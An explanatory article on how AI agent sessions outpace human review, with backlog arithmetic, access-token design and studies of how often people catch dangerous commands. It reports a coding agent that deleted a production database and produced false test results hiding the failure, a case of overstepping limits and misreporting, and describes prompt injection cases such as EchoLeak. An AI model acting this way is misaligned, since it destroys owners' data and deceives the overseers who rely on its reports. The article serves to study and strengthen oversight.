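# AI agent sessions that run more commands than a person can review

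## What an approved agent session is and why its length matters

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task using tools such as a command shell, a database or a web service. The model picks an action, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) similarly defines an agent as software that perceives its environment, reasons about it, makes decisions and acts on its own towards set objectives. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks and guidance on countering them.

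A command is any action that an agent takes through a tool, and a session is the period in which the agent may act under one approval. People often give that approval at the start, and the agent then runs commands faster than anyone can read them. A longer session leaves more commands unread, and any one of them may do damage.

For example, an online shop's production server, the live machine that customers use, might start returning errors at night. The engineer on call gives an agent access over SSH (secure shell, the standard way to run commands on a remote machine) and asks it to fix the fault. The agent lists the running processes, reads the logs, finds that the disk is full, deletes some old files, corrects a setting and restarts the database. Deleting a directory can be irreversible and reading a log changes nothing, but each appears on the screen as one line of text and may finish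 within a second. The engineer may need several minutes to check that the delete command has the right path.

### What a person can approve

The engineer can approve this repair command by command, as a plan, or as a whole session. If the repair took 200 commands, approving each one would mean 200 interruptions. The engineer could not leave the screen, and the agent would spend most of the session waiting for answers. The engineer would see every command before it ran, but may look less closely at the 150th than at the first, because attention declines as requests accumulate. This effect is called approval fatigue.

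Approving a plan takes far less of the engineer's time. The agent writes down what it is going to do (free some disk space, correct the setting, restart the database), the engineer reads three lines and agrees, and the agent asks again only if the plan has to change. The engineer might be interrupted two or three times in all. But the engineer has approved a written description that could cover very different commands. "Free some disk space" could mean deleting last month's logs or deleting the only backups. Unless something compares each command with the plan as it runs, approving a plan amounts to approving the whole session with a better statement of its purpose.

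Approving a session interrupts the engineer once. The engineer decides whether this agent may use this access for, say, the next hour, and no longer judges individual commands.

OWASP recommends mixing the levels by automating low-risk approvals, keeping people for high-impact ones, and asking for explicit consent when a tool touches financial, medical or administrative functions. *The Agent Access Model*, a scheme from the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare, applies the same idea by making human oversight the exception and having people approve only the decisions that warrant it. Both approaches depend on sorting actions by risk, which is hard in a shell because the command that deletes old logs may differ by a single word from the one that deletes the customer database.

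### Access that ends with the task

Approving a session grants access, and that access has its own duration. Standing access is permission that an account holds whether or not anyone is using it. *What is just-in-time access?* (Badman and Kosinski, 2026) describes an administrator who needs a database a few times a month but can reconfigure it at any time. Anyone who steals that administrator's password can do the same. Badman and Kosinski, who write for IBM, cite the company's figures showing that breaches involving stolen or compromised credentials took roughly 246 days to contain.

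Just-in-time access replaces the permanent permission with a temporary one. A person or program requests access to a particular system, giving a reason and a time frame. The access system checks the requester's identity. If a person approves the request or a policy allows it, the permission starts with a fixed time limit. The access system removes the permission automatically when the task finishes or the time runs out, so nobody has to remember to do it.

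Such a grant usually takes the form of an access token, a piece of data that a system accepts as proof that the holder may do certain things. Systems stop accepting the token after its expiry time. Anyone who holds a plain token can use it, so Cloudflare's scheme ties each token to a secret key that stays with the agent's software, and a copied token does not work without that key.

An agent's session can last longer than its token's lifetime. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, describes a broker model in which an agent can renew its token before it expires. Each renewal is logged, the number of renewals is capped, and a renewal cannot widen the agent's permissions. A ten-minute token with eleven permitted renewals allows a two-hour session, but an engineer who looked only at the token's expiry would think the session was limited to ten minutes.

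Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes a demonstration on a server much like the shop's. Okta sells identity and access software and ran the demonstration on its own lab infrastructure. A security analyst logged in with a second authentication factor and told an agent to investigate a production server. The agent's software exchanged the analyst's login for a token that named both the analyst and the agent. Okta's access system checked the token against its policy, issued a short-lived SSH certificate and created a server account that it removed when the session ended. The agent could reach the server only through a gateway and never held a credential in readable form. Getting from the analyst's browser to a working shell took 37 seconds. The agent's first command found a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can send commands to the machine.

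One of Okta's tests shows how permissions can block a command that the model has agreed to run. The language model reliably refused to read the file that stores the server's password data. It was less firm about analysing the memory map of a running process, which an investigator might plausibly want, and it agreed after a few attempts. But the operating system blocked the command because the session's policy did not allow it. This agent had read-only access, whereas a repair agent must be able to delete files and restart services. A policy that lets it delete files in a directory also lets it delete the wrong files there.

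### Limits that suit a person at a keyboard

Session limits are usually set in time, which is a fair proxy for how much work a human administrator does. Someone who reads each result and thinks before typing the next command might run about a hundred commands in an hour. A colleague could follow along, or read the log afterwards without spending the whole day on it. Nobody had to set a separate limit on the number of commands, because the time limit effectively set one.

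The same one-hour limit does little to restrict how many commands an agent runs. At one command every three seconds, again an illustrative figure, an agent runs 1,200 in an hour. A colleague who could keep up with a person's commands would fall far behind.

The idle limit, which ends a session after a period without activity, is less effective. It protects against someone walking away from an unlocked screen, but an agent working on a long task may never pause long enough to trigger it. Login checks have a similar weakness. An administrator who has to enter a fresh code is presumably present, but an agent's software can renew a token when nobody is there.

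Badman and Kosinski find that human approval of access breaks down in the same way. A person who requests sensitive access can often wait for someone else to approve it. A service account, which belongs to a program, may request access thousands of times a day, so the system approves those requests by policy. They also point out that a compromised session lasts only until it expires. But how much an intruder or a mistaken agent can do in that time depends on how fast the commands run, which the time limit doesn't restrict.

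OWASP warns that the identities agents use may lack session-based oversight. It recommends continuous reauthentication for long-running AI sessions, short-lived credentials, and preapproved durations for elevated privileges. It gives no numbers for these, and continuous reauthentication will add little oversight if the agent's software answers every check by itself.

### Three routes to harm

The simplest failure, which needs no attacker, is that the agent misjudges its task or goes beyond it. For example, an agent told to free disk space might delete the directory that holds the shop's backups. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes how a system can be "working as designed" and still do things a person would be unlikely to approve, because the boundaries were unclear, the permissions too broad or tool use too loosely governed.

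The best-known case involves a coding agent from Replit, an online programming service. OWASP reports that the agent made up a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. It blames poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran outside any sandbox (an isolated environment) and unchecked prompts. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the agent invented a maintenance task for itself and ran the command that deleted a production database. The accounts agree on the deletion and the misleading reports but do not settle the cause. An owner setting up a session should probably not wait for the cause to become clear.

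A second route is through the text the agent reads. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably separate them, so they may follow an instruction planted in a document. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An outsider could send the shop's server a web request containing such an instruction, which the server would log and the agent would read during the repair. Every command that followed could come from the agent's own account and stay within its permissions. In EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant, a hidden instruction in an email led the assistant to leak data using the victim's permissions, without the victim clicking on anything. According to OWASP, an attacker also got a destructive prompt into the code repository of Amazon's Q coding agent, and Amazon unknowingly published it in an update that reached thousands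 of developers, but the prompt failed to run as intended.

A longer session gives the agent more text to read, and so more chances to encounter a planted instruction. It also gives the attacker more time to use the agent once it starts following that instruction.

Finally, someone else can take over the credential, even though the agent itself may be working perfectly. OWASP describes a hypothetical attacker who finds an agent's long-lived token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to move between a company's services, undetected, until someone revokes or replaces it. The token gives the attacker direct access to the systems, bypassing the agent's safeguards. A credential can also reach the wrong agent without being stolen. In a hypothetical example from Sotiropoulos, a programming assistant's powerful token leaks, during a handover of work, to a lesser agent that was never meant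 to have it. An attacker then sends that agent a request, and it deletes a private code repository or makes it public.

### Where the risk sits in OWASP's lists

OWASP keeps two relevant lists. *Agentic AI* lists seventeen threats, numbered T1 to T17. The shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP released in December 2025 as its 2026 edition, groups the risks into ten categories. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners with the work. The category names below follow the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

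| Route to harm | In the server repair | Threat list | Top 10 for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misjudges or exceeds its task | It deletes the backups to free disk space | T7 Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | ASI10 Rogue Agents |
| Text redirects the agent | A log entry carries a planted instruction | T2 Tool Misuse; T6 Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack; ASI02 Tool Misuse |
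| Someone takes over the credential | A thief uses a copied token | T9 Identity Spoofing & Impersonation | ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse |

The top row is the loosest fit. OWASP separates T7 from random error, and Sotiropoulos describes rogue agents as compromised or malicious. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong path in a delete command, doesn't fit neatly into either list, even though it can also destroy backups.

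The OWASP entry closest to the reviewer's problem is T10, Overwhelming Human in the Loop. A human in the loop is a person whose decision the system waits for. OWASP defines T10 as a threat to systems with human oversight that aims "to exploit human cognitive limitations or compromise interaction frameworks". In OWASP's fuller description, attackers send people so many requests for intervention that they rush their approvals. OWASP says systems are vulnerable when people cannot keep up with the work of many agents.

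T10 is close to the problem of a long session, but it concerns a reviewer who gets too many questions. Under session approval, the engineer gets only one, and after that the agent doesn't have to ask anything. OWASP's remedies for T10 include fewer notifications and automatic approval of low-risk actions. These are sensible when a reviewer is overloaded, but a team that takes them far enough ends up with session approval.

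The Top 10 has no direct counterpart to T10. ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, covers people who approve harmful actions because an agent's explanation sounded confident. ASI08, Cascading Failures, covers faults that spread from one agent to others. According to the trade outlet SC Media, one theme of the document is that compromises can spread faster than humans can reason about them. Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a named example to six of the ten categories, but not to these two. Neither list has an entry for session length. Length is better understood as something that makes the listed risks worse, because a longer session can run more commands before a person checks them.

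Three measures reduce the harm. Limits end a session after a set time or number of commands, and the agent then needs new approval to continue. In live monitoring, a person or program watches the session as it runs and can pause it. Revocation withdraws the agent's access before it expires.

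## Working out how far a session outruns its reviewer

An engineer who has approved a whole session can still try to read the commands as they run. Whether they can keep up depends mostly on the command rate, r, which is the number of commands the agent runs per minute, and the review capacity, c, which is the number a reviewer can read and judge per minute. In a session of T minutes, the agent runs rT commands and the reviewer gets through at most cT of them. When r exceeds c, the backlog of commands that have run but not been reviewed grows by r − c every minute, and the unreviewed share at the end is 1 − c/r.

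Halving the session length T halves the number of unread commands but doesn't change the share of commands that go unread.

### An hour at 20 commands a minute

At 20 commands a minute, the agent repairing the online shop's server runs 1,200 commands in a 60-minute session. If the engineer needs 15 seconds to judge each one, c is 4, and the engineer reviews 240 commands during the session. The remaining 960, or 80% of the total, would take four more hours to review.

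An engineer who reads the log in order also falls further behind as the session goes on. The agent runs its 600th command 30 minutes into the session, and the engineer reaches it after 150 minutes, an hour and a half after the session ends. If that command deleted the backups, the engineer finds out two hours after it ran. When the session ends, the engineer is still reading commands from its twelfth minute.

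When agents work in parallel, their rates add. Five agents at this speed give r = 100, so they run 6,000 commands in the hour and leave 5,760 unread, which would take the reviewer 24 hours to read. Some engineers do run agents in parallel. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post for the AI company Anthropic, quotes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks on them when he needs to.

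### How fast agents run commands

Twenty commands a minute is fast for an agent. The best measurement comes from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers published logs of their own daily work with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The logs cover 43 developers, 4,265 sessions and 432,510 tool calls, which are commands in the sense used here. The agents spent 2,783 hours working on requests, so they averaged about 2.6 commands a minute. A reviewer who needed 15 seconds per command and did nothing else could keep up with one such agent by reading for 39 minutes of every hour, but could not keep up with two.

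For short periods, an agent can run commands much faster than its average rate. In these logs, a step is one call to the language model plus any commands that result from it. The median step took the model about 5 seconds and its tools a tenth of a second, and the average step contained 1.2 commands. An agent that makes typical steps one after another therefore runs about 14 commands a minute. The average rate is much lower because a few commands take very long. Commands that lasted over a minute were 4% of the total but took up 85% of the time spent running tools. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a similar spread within a single coding run, where a software installation took 171 times as long as the quickest text edit. A reviewer can catch up while the agent waits for a long command to finish.

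Data from commercial use falls between the two rates. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analysed a Microsoft coding agent and found that the median gap between commands was somewhere from 6 to 10 seconds, which is 6 to 10 commands a minute. Long waits barely affect a median, so this figure describes the agent's usual pace when it is busy.

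Both r and T should cover only the time the agent spends working. Zhu and colleagues found that the person's thinking time made up 92% of the time their sessions were open. Dividing the commands by the full open time would give about 0.2 commands a minute, a rate any reviewer could keep up with. A person can read the backlog while the agent is idle, but those commands have already run.

Averages are also a poor guide to how many commands one session contains. The median session in the same logs had 25 commands, the mean was 101, and the top 1% had at least 1,438. At 15 seconds per command, 25 commands take about 6 minutes to read, 101 take about 25 minutes, and 1,438 take about 6 hours. The Microsoft data is similarly skewed, with a median of 10 and a calculated mean of roughly 116. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) counted 5,816 commands in 153 Claude Code sessions at a training workshop for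 scientific data curators, an average of about 38 per session. Most sessions are therefore short enough for someone to read in full, and the problem comes from a small number of very long ones.

### How long agents work without a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the main study of how long agents run before they stop. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, it measured turns, which start when the agent begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

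The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users grew rapidly and people returned to more tightly defined work after the holidays. At 20 commands a minute, a 45-second turn contains 15 commands and a 45-minute turn contains 900, of which a reviewer with c = 4 would miss 720. At the 2.6 commands a minute that Zhu and colleagues measured, the 45-minute turn contains about 117, and the same reviewer could read them all.

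Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect measure of how much an agent does. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn. An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, to handle parts of a task, and these may run at the same time. Both shorten turns and raise the command rate, so turn lengths could stay the same while the reviewer's job gets harder.

Newer figures come from two sources. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a Stanford collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions, with data up to September 2026. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from Jellyfish Research, uses Claude Code usage data from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams.

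| Source | What it timed | Median | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code turns, late 2025 to early 2026 | 45 seconds | 99.9th percentile: over 45 minutes at its peak |
| Zhu and colleagues | User requests, September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 99th percentile: 44 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code sessions, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 99.9th percentile: 94 minutes |
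| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code turns, up to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 99.9th percentile: 55 minutes |

These rows can't be read as a trend because the users differ. Zhu and colleagues recorded researchers who build and test large systems, and 1% of their requests ran about as long as Anthropic's longest 0.1%. Baumann and colleagues recorded open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. The Jellyfish times include idle waiting, and in one run of more than three hours, the agent spent most of the time waiting for an automated build. Still, in all four sources, the typical run lasts a minute or less and a few last most of an hour or longer.

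A change in Claude Code's default settings has probably made unattended stretches longer since the February study. Users previously had to approve each command. In the new default, called auto mode, a program judges each command and blocks those that look harmful. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This is the company's own figure, and the post gives no starting value in minutes. The 45-second median shouldn't be multiplied by nine, since the two posts may not count interruptions in the same way. The post also describes an agent at Nuro that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. At 2.6 commands a minute, seven hours comes to about 1,090 commands, or four and a half hours of reading.

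The formulas also assume that somebody is reading throughout. In 83% of the longest turns that Jellyfish Research recorded, the person was active for 30% of the time or less. Some people may have watched the screen without typing, which usage data can't detect, but c was probably close to zero for much of those turns.

### How long a review takes

The 15-second review time is an assumption, and the results are sensitive to it. At 2.6 commands a minute, a reviewer falls behind if reviews take longer than 23 seconds on average.

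Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each user prompt led to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output, though some prompts led to more than 100 actions. Reading 2,400 words at 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for prose, takes 10 minutes, or one minute per action. A reviewer who read all of it would have a capacity of c = 1 and would miss 62% of the commands even at the measured average rate. Someone who skips the agent's explanations and reads only the commands will go faster, though code usually takes longer to read than prose.

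The amount to review also depends on who gives the instructions. Prompts from people the study rated as novices at the task led to about 5 actions and 600 words, while prompts from experts led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. The people best able to judge the commands therefore have the most to review.

### Filtering out harmless commands

A reviewer doesn't need to review every command. Many only read information, as when the repair agent lists the running processes. If 90% of the 20 commands a minute are harmless reads like this, and a filter lets them through without review, 2 a minute remain. The engineer can judge those in half of each minute, so no backlog builds up.

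| Setup, with c = 4 | Commands to review per minute | Unread after an hour | Further reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20 | 960 | 4 hours |
| One agent, 90% filtered out | 2 | 0 | None |
| Five agents | 100 | 5,760 | 24 hours |
| Five agents, 90% filtered out | 10 | 360 | 1.5 hours |

The reviewer keeps up as long as the filter passes on less than c/r of the commands to them. At this speed, the limit is 20% for one agent and 4% for five, so a filter that is good enough for one agent can fail badly when an engineer runs several.

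Whether 90% is realistic depends on the work. Before auto mode existed, the engineer at Nuro built his own filter, using a small language model that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of records from agents that develop scientific ideas, reading and retrieval make up 87.7% of commands, close to the assumed 90%.

In coding, by contrast, reading files, searching them and fetching web pages accounted for only about 23% of the almost 2 million commands that Baumann and colleagues sorted by type. A filter that automatically approved just those would still send the engineer about 15 commands a minute. More than 45% were shell commands, which can do anything from listing a directory to deleting it. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) makes a similar observation about shell commands such as `ls`, which only lists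 files. A useful filter therefore has to examine what each command does, not just which tool runs it.

Even a filter that did this well would leave the reviewer little spare capacity. File edits, newly written files and network commands together made up 17.9% of the commands in the Stanford data. In a session running 20 commands a minute, that is about 3.6 a minute, just under the reviewer's limit of 4, and that excludes deletions, software builds and changes to a code repository. A team could also let edits through without review if it can easily undo them, which is often harder on a production server than in a code repository.

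Anthropic's February study gives a more hopeful figure. Claude rated nearly a million commands from agents that other companies had built, and judged only 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible. In the example, that would be about ten an hour, few enough for a person to review. But Claude rated each command without seeing the full session, and some reversible actions do serious harm, such as copying a customer database to the wrong place.

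Reads that look harmless carry some risk too. If the filter hides a read of a log file containing a planted instruction, the engineer never sees the text that redirected the agent. The first sign of trouble will be the agent's next command that the filter passes on to the engineer.

### How long a flagged command waits

A reviewer who keeps up on average will still have a queue at times, because commands do not arrive evenly. Queueing theory has a simple formula for the mean time a command waits before the reviewer starts on it:

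mean wait = r / (c(c − r))

Here r counts only the commands that the filter sends for review. With c = 4, the mean wait at 2 commands a minute is 2/(4 × 2) = 0.25 minutes, or 15 seconds. At 3.6 a minute, it is 3.6/(4 × 0.4) = 2.25 minutes. Increasing the share of commands sent for review from 10% to 18% therefore makes the wait nine times as long.

The agent may keep running commands during that wait. With 15 seconds added for the review itself, a harmful command at the higher rate goes unjudged for two and a half minutes, long enough for an agent running 20 commands a minute to run 50 more. At the lower rate it can run 10. If the agent instead stops for a decision on each flagged command, it runs nothing in the meantime, but the repair takes longer.

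The formula holds for one reviewer when commands arrive at random and independently of one another, and review times vary at random, with most short and a few long. It also holds only when r is smaller than c. Otherwise the queue keeps growing and the backlog formula applies. If every review took exactly 15 seconds, the mean wait would be half as long.

Real agents issue commands in bunches, which breaks the formula's assumption of random arrivals. The research agents in *IdeaTrail* issued an average of 3.27 commands per message and as many as 13. If flagged commands arrived three at a time, still averaging 2 a minute, the batch version of the formula would give a mean wait of 45 seconds instead of 15. The effect should be smaller for coding agents, since the steps that Zhu and colleagues logged contained only 1.2 commands on average. But coding agents also bunch commands together during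 busy spells, so the simple formula's result is best treated as a lower estimate of the wait.

### When one command contains many steps

All these calculations treat a command as one unit of work. But the repair agent could write a 40-line script that deletes old files, changes settings and restarts services, and run it with one command. The log entry for that command might contain only the script's name. To judge it, the engineer has to open the file, which the agent wrote several commands earlier, and follow all 40 lines. A loop is worse, because one short line can repeat the same deletion in hundreds of directories.

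Counting the steps inside each command can raise the total a great deal. If 10% of the 1,200 commands in the example were scripts of 30 steps each, the session would contain 4,680 steps, nearly four times the command count. The data from Baumann and colleagues include loops, build tools and programs that run scripts, but their categories don't show how many steps each command contained.

Subagents can also run commands that don't appear in the main agent's log. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent used at least one subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* reports one set of coding tests in which a call to a subagent took nearly a minute. At 20 commands a minute, a subagent could run about 19 commands in that time, while the main agent's log might show only one.

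The command count sometimes overstates how much there is to review. Codex has a separate command for sending input to a running program, and it often uses this just to wait for the program to finish. About a quarter of the Codex commands that Zhu and colleagues could time were of this type, and most of them probably need very little review.

The understatement may get worse as developers make agents more efficient. Zhu and colleagues recommend combining several tool calls into one, because each switch between the model and its tools takes time. This would lower r and so the backlog the formula gives, but the engineer would have just as much to read. A team that uses r to judge its sessions should therefore count the steps inside scripts and the commands that subagents run.

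## How many dangerous commands people catch

The backlog formula counts a command as reviewed once someone has read it, but a person can read a command that deletes the backups and still approve it. In a test with more than a thousand people, participants approved about six of every seven dangerous commands.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people catch dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the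 displayed text had changed.

The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Chance would move that figure by about two percentage points either way. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

These rates give a rough idea of how well command-by-command approval would protect the online shop. Suppose the repair takes 200 commands, and one of them, equally likely to come at any point, would destroy the backups. If the engineer has a 17% chance of refusing that command when it is among the first 50 and a 5% chance when it comes later, the engineer would answer 200 prompts and have an 8% chance overall of refusing it.

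### What a person adds to an automated reviewer

Anthropic also tested auto mode, its automated reviewer, on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

The company also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Auto mode and the testers therefore both stopped 137 commands (937 − 800, or 143 − 6), and neither stopped the remaining 110.

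| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, the testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed, or about 5%. Requiring a tester's approval for every command as well would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

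Testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the program missed. They would have refused about 16 if those commands had been no harder for people to catch than the others. They probably refused fewer because some commands looked less dangerous than others to both the program and people. With only six refusals, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, but even at 11%, a person would miss most of what the program missed.

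Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the stakes are high, as with changes to production infrastructure such as the shop's server. This advice is compatible with the test results if the person carefully reviews a few important commands instead of answering every prompt in a session. But the test did not measure how well people review commands this way.

### Reasons to doubt the result

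Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. An outside vendor ran the sessions and recorded the answers, which makes the result somewhat more credible, but nobody independent appears to have repeated the test. In a blog commentary with the same title as Anthropic's post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is the better solution. He notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

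The post doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how many safe commands the testers and the program refused, which would help in judging the comparison. A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The post also calls the participants "professional testers" in one place and developers in a chart caption, as reproduced by Willison. An experienced server administrator might do better than a tester or a developer.

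The testers also had no stake in the code, and people seem to be less careful when they think little can go wrong. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A tester in an artificial environment could reasonably have thought that approving a bad command would hurt nobody. An engineer working on the company's live server would probably refuse more commands.

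Other features of the test should have made the dangerous command easier to catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous and replaced whatever the agent was about to do. Real mistakes often look much like the right command, and someone who approves an obviously destructive command is unlikely to notice a wrong directory name.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less reliable than the overall figure because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts and so make up more of the late group. For example, suppose careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands and hurried ones catch 3%, and neither group's attention ever declines. If 64% of the early group are careful but only 10% of the late group are, the rates would be 17% and 5%. Randomizing when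 the swap happens would not remove this problem, because only people who reach 50 prompts can receive a late swap.

A shorter session or a break will help if attention fades as prompts accumulate, but not if the late group simply contains more people who never read the prompts. Both are probably true to some extent, but the published figures can't separate the two effects.

The test measured answers to prompts, where the agent waits for a decision. It did not measure how often someone notices a dangerous command while watching a running session or reading its log. If a log reader also caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands they read, an engineer who got through a fifth of the commands, as in the example at 20 commands a minute, would catch under 3% of all the dangerous ones by the time the session ended. The 13.6% rate is a guess for log reading. A reader who can see the results of earlier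 commands might do better, and one who follows a fast-scrolling screen might do worse.

### A test in which people did better

People refused far more in a smaller, independently funded experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond it. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

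These participants also had no stake in the outcome, since the accounts and money were not real. So the lack of a stake can't by itself explain why the coding testers caught so few dangerous commands.

Yan's prompts were very different. There were only 18, and each described an action in plain words, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the task, so participants met something to refuse every few prompts, whereas the coding testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. Participants spent 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each, roughly half the 15 seconds assumed earlier. People can apparently make fairly good decisions at that speed when the prompt describes what will happen.

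An action can overreach without being dangerous, though. One of the seven actions, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, would have done little harm, and 30 of the 34 people approved it. The closest match to a dangerous shell command was the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which 12 of the 34 approved, so about 65% refused. That refusal rate is still nearly five times the rate in the coding test.

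Yan also tried letting people set rules before the day began. For each type of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, 35 participants chose whether the assistant could always act, must ask, or could never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an overreach action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% among people who had set no rules and were asked about every action. Overall, the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. People may have felt that their rules had already set the boundary, but the experiment can't show why they approved more. A team that relies on "ask" rules therefore still depends on how well its people judge each request.

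### Why people approve dangerous commands

Approval fatigue is the usual explanation for why people miss dangerous commands, and the psychology behind it predates AI agents. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for occasional irregular jumps in its pointer, a task modelled on watching a radar screen. They missed more jumps as time went on. Psychologists call this decline in attention to rare signals the vigilance decrement. An engineer approving an agent's commands has a similar task, since nearly all the commands are harmless and a dangerous one looks much like the rest.

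Repetition also makes people respond less to what they see, an effect called habituation. Salerno and colleagues cite research that found it in people who repeatedly saw the same computer security warnings. Quickly approving a harmless prompt also brings a reward, because the work continues and nothing bad happens. In Salerno and colleagues' own survey, 33.6% of respondents admitted becoming less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds, which is close to the pace of a busy agent in the Microsoft data.

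Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and to look less hard for signs that it is wrong. Researchers first studied it in settings such as aircraft cockpits. Unlike fatigue, it can affect a reviewer's first decision. Someone who thinks the agent is competent may approve a strange command, assuming there is a good reason for it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure.

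Fatigue within a session explains only part of why testers missed dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. They already missed about 83% of them early in their sessions, before reaching 50 prompts. The miss rate later rose by another 12 percentage points. The testers may have trusted the agent from the start, brought the habit of clicking through prompts from earlier work, or cared little about an artificial project. Resting between sessions might not fix any of these problems.

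Poor approval prompts make dangerous commands harder to catch. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agent products ask for approval and finds that most prompts show a raw command on a single line. Products usually save more detailed displays, such as a preview of changes to a file, for file edits and plans. If a command deletes a directory, the shop's engineer sees the path but not what the directory contains, how large it is, or whether a copy exists.

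Sometimes a command reveals almost nothing about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. Better wording would help with uninformative prompts, but not when the user has turned prompts off.

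A filter that sends people fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, though perhaps by less than a team would hope. In the earlier example, the filter let 90% of the commands through without review, but the engineer still had to judge 2 commands a minute and would reach the 50th after 25 minutes. Those 50 would be more varied and riskier than the ones the testers saw, which might keep the engineer more alert.

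### Amazon's case against repeated approval

In a 2026 interview with The Register, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued that companies should not treat a human in the loop as the best available protection. He said that people who are repeatedly asked to approve or reject an agent's actions do a good job, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." The Next Web recounts the interview in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*.

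Brandwine's argument rests on the normalisation of deviance, in which people in an organisation take shortcuts, see no bad result, and come to treat the shortcuts as normal. His example is a nurse in a hospital emergency room who responds to every alarm on the first day. After weeks of false alarms, the nurse becomes less responsive and eventually misses a real emergency, even though a patient's life depends on responding. He sees little reason to expect more discipline from someone approving an agent's commands.

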